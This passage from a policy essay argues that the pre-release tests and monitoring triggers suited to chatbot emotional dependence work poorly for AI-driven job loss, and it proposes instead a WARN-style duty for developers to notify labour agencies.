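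The trigger could still fail. A company might train its chatbot to stop users from mentioning their loneliness, which would remove the signs of dependence without reducing it. Regularly surveying volunteers in both groups about their wellbeing and time with other people would make dependence harder to hide. Four weeks might also be too short for dependence to develop, so the company should continue the comparison with a smaller group.

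### Why the same design fails for job loss

A developer would have trouble measuring whether a similar trigger for job loss had been met. It can observe the people who use its chatbot, but a claims handler who loses work because an insurer uses the developer's model may never have used the chatbot. The developer can see how many claims the model processes, but not the insurer's payroll.

A four-week comparison would also be far too short. An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers, 15% of whom leave each year, would lose about 12 in four weeks. If it used AI instead of hiring replacements, it would have 12 fewer workers without dismissing anyone, and the developer would have no layoff to detect. The payroll studies found the same pattern among young workers.

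A test before release avoids these problems, but using one to protect jobs would mean limiting how useful a model could be, because a model that scores better on claims handling is a greater threat to jobs. Tests for emotional reliance don't involve this trade-off, since a better score means a safer chatbot.

There is also no obvious fix to require for job losses. OpenAI can't make a model excellent at claims handling and also ensure that insurers still need as many claims handlers, whereas it can teach a chatbot to encourage friendships without making it worse at most other tasks.

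Clinicians can judge whether someone's attachment to a chatbot is damaging their life. An outside panel could estimate how many jobs a model put at risk, but it would have no accepted standard for judging whether that number was too high.

A duty to give notice would suit job loss better. American law already requires many large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but it doesn't prohibit the layoffs. A similar law could require developers to test a new model on tasks from common occupations and send the results to labour agencies before release. If the model performed as well as experienced workers on most tasks in an occupation, the developer would have to publish a warning and later share data on how businesses used the model.
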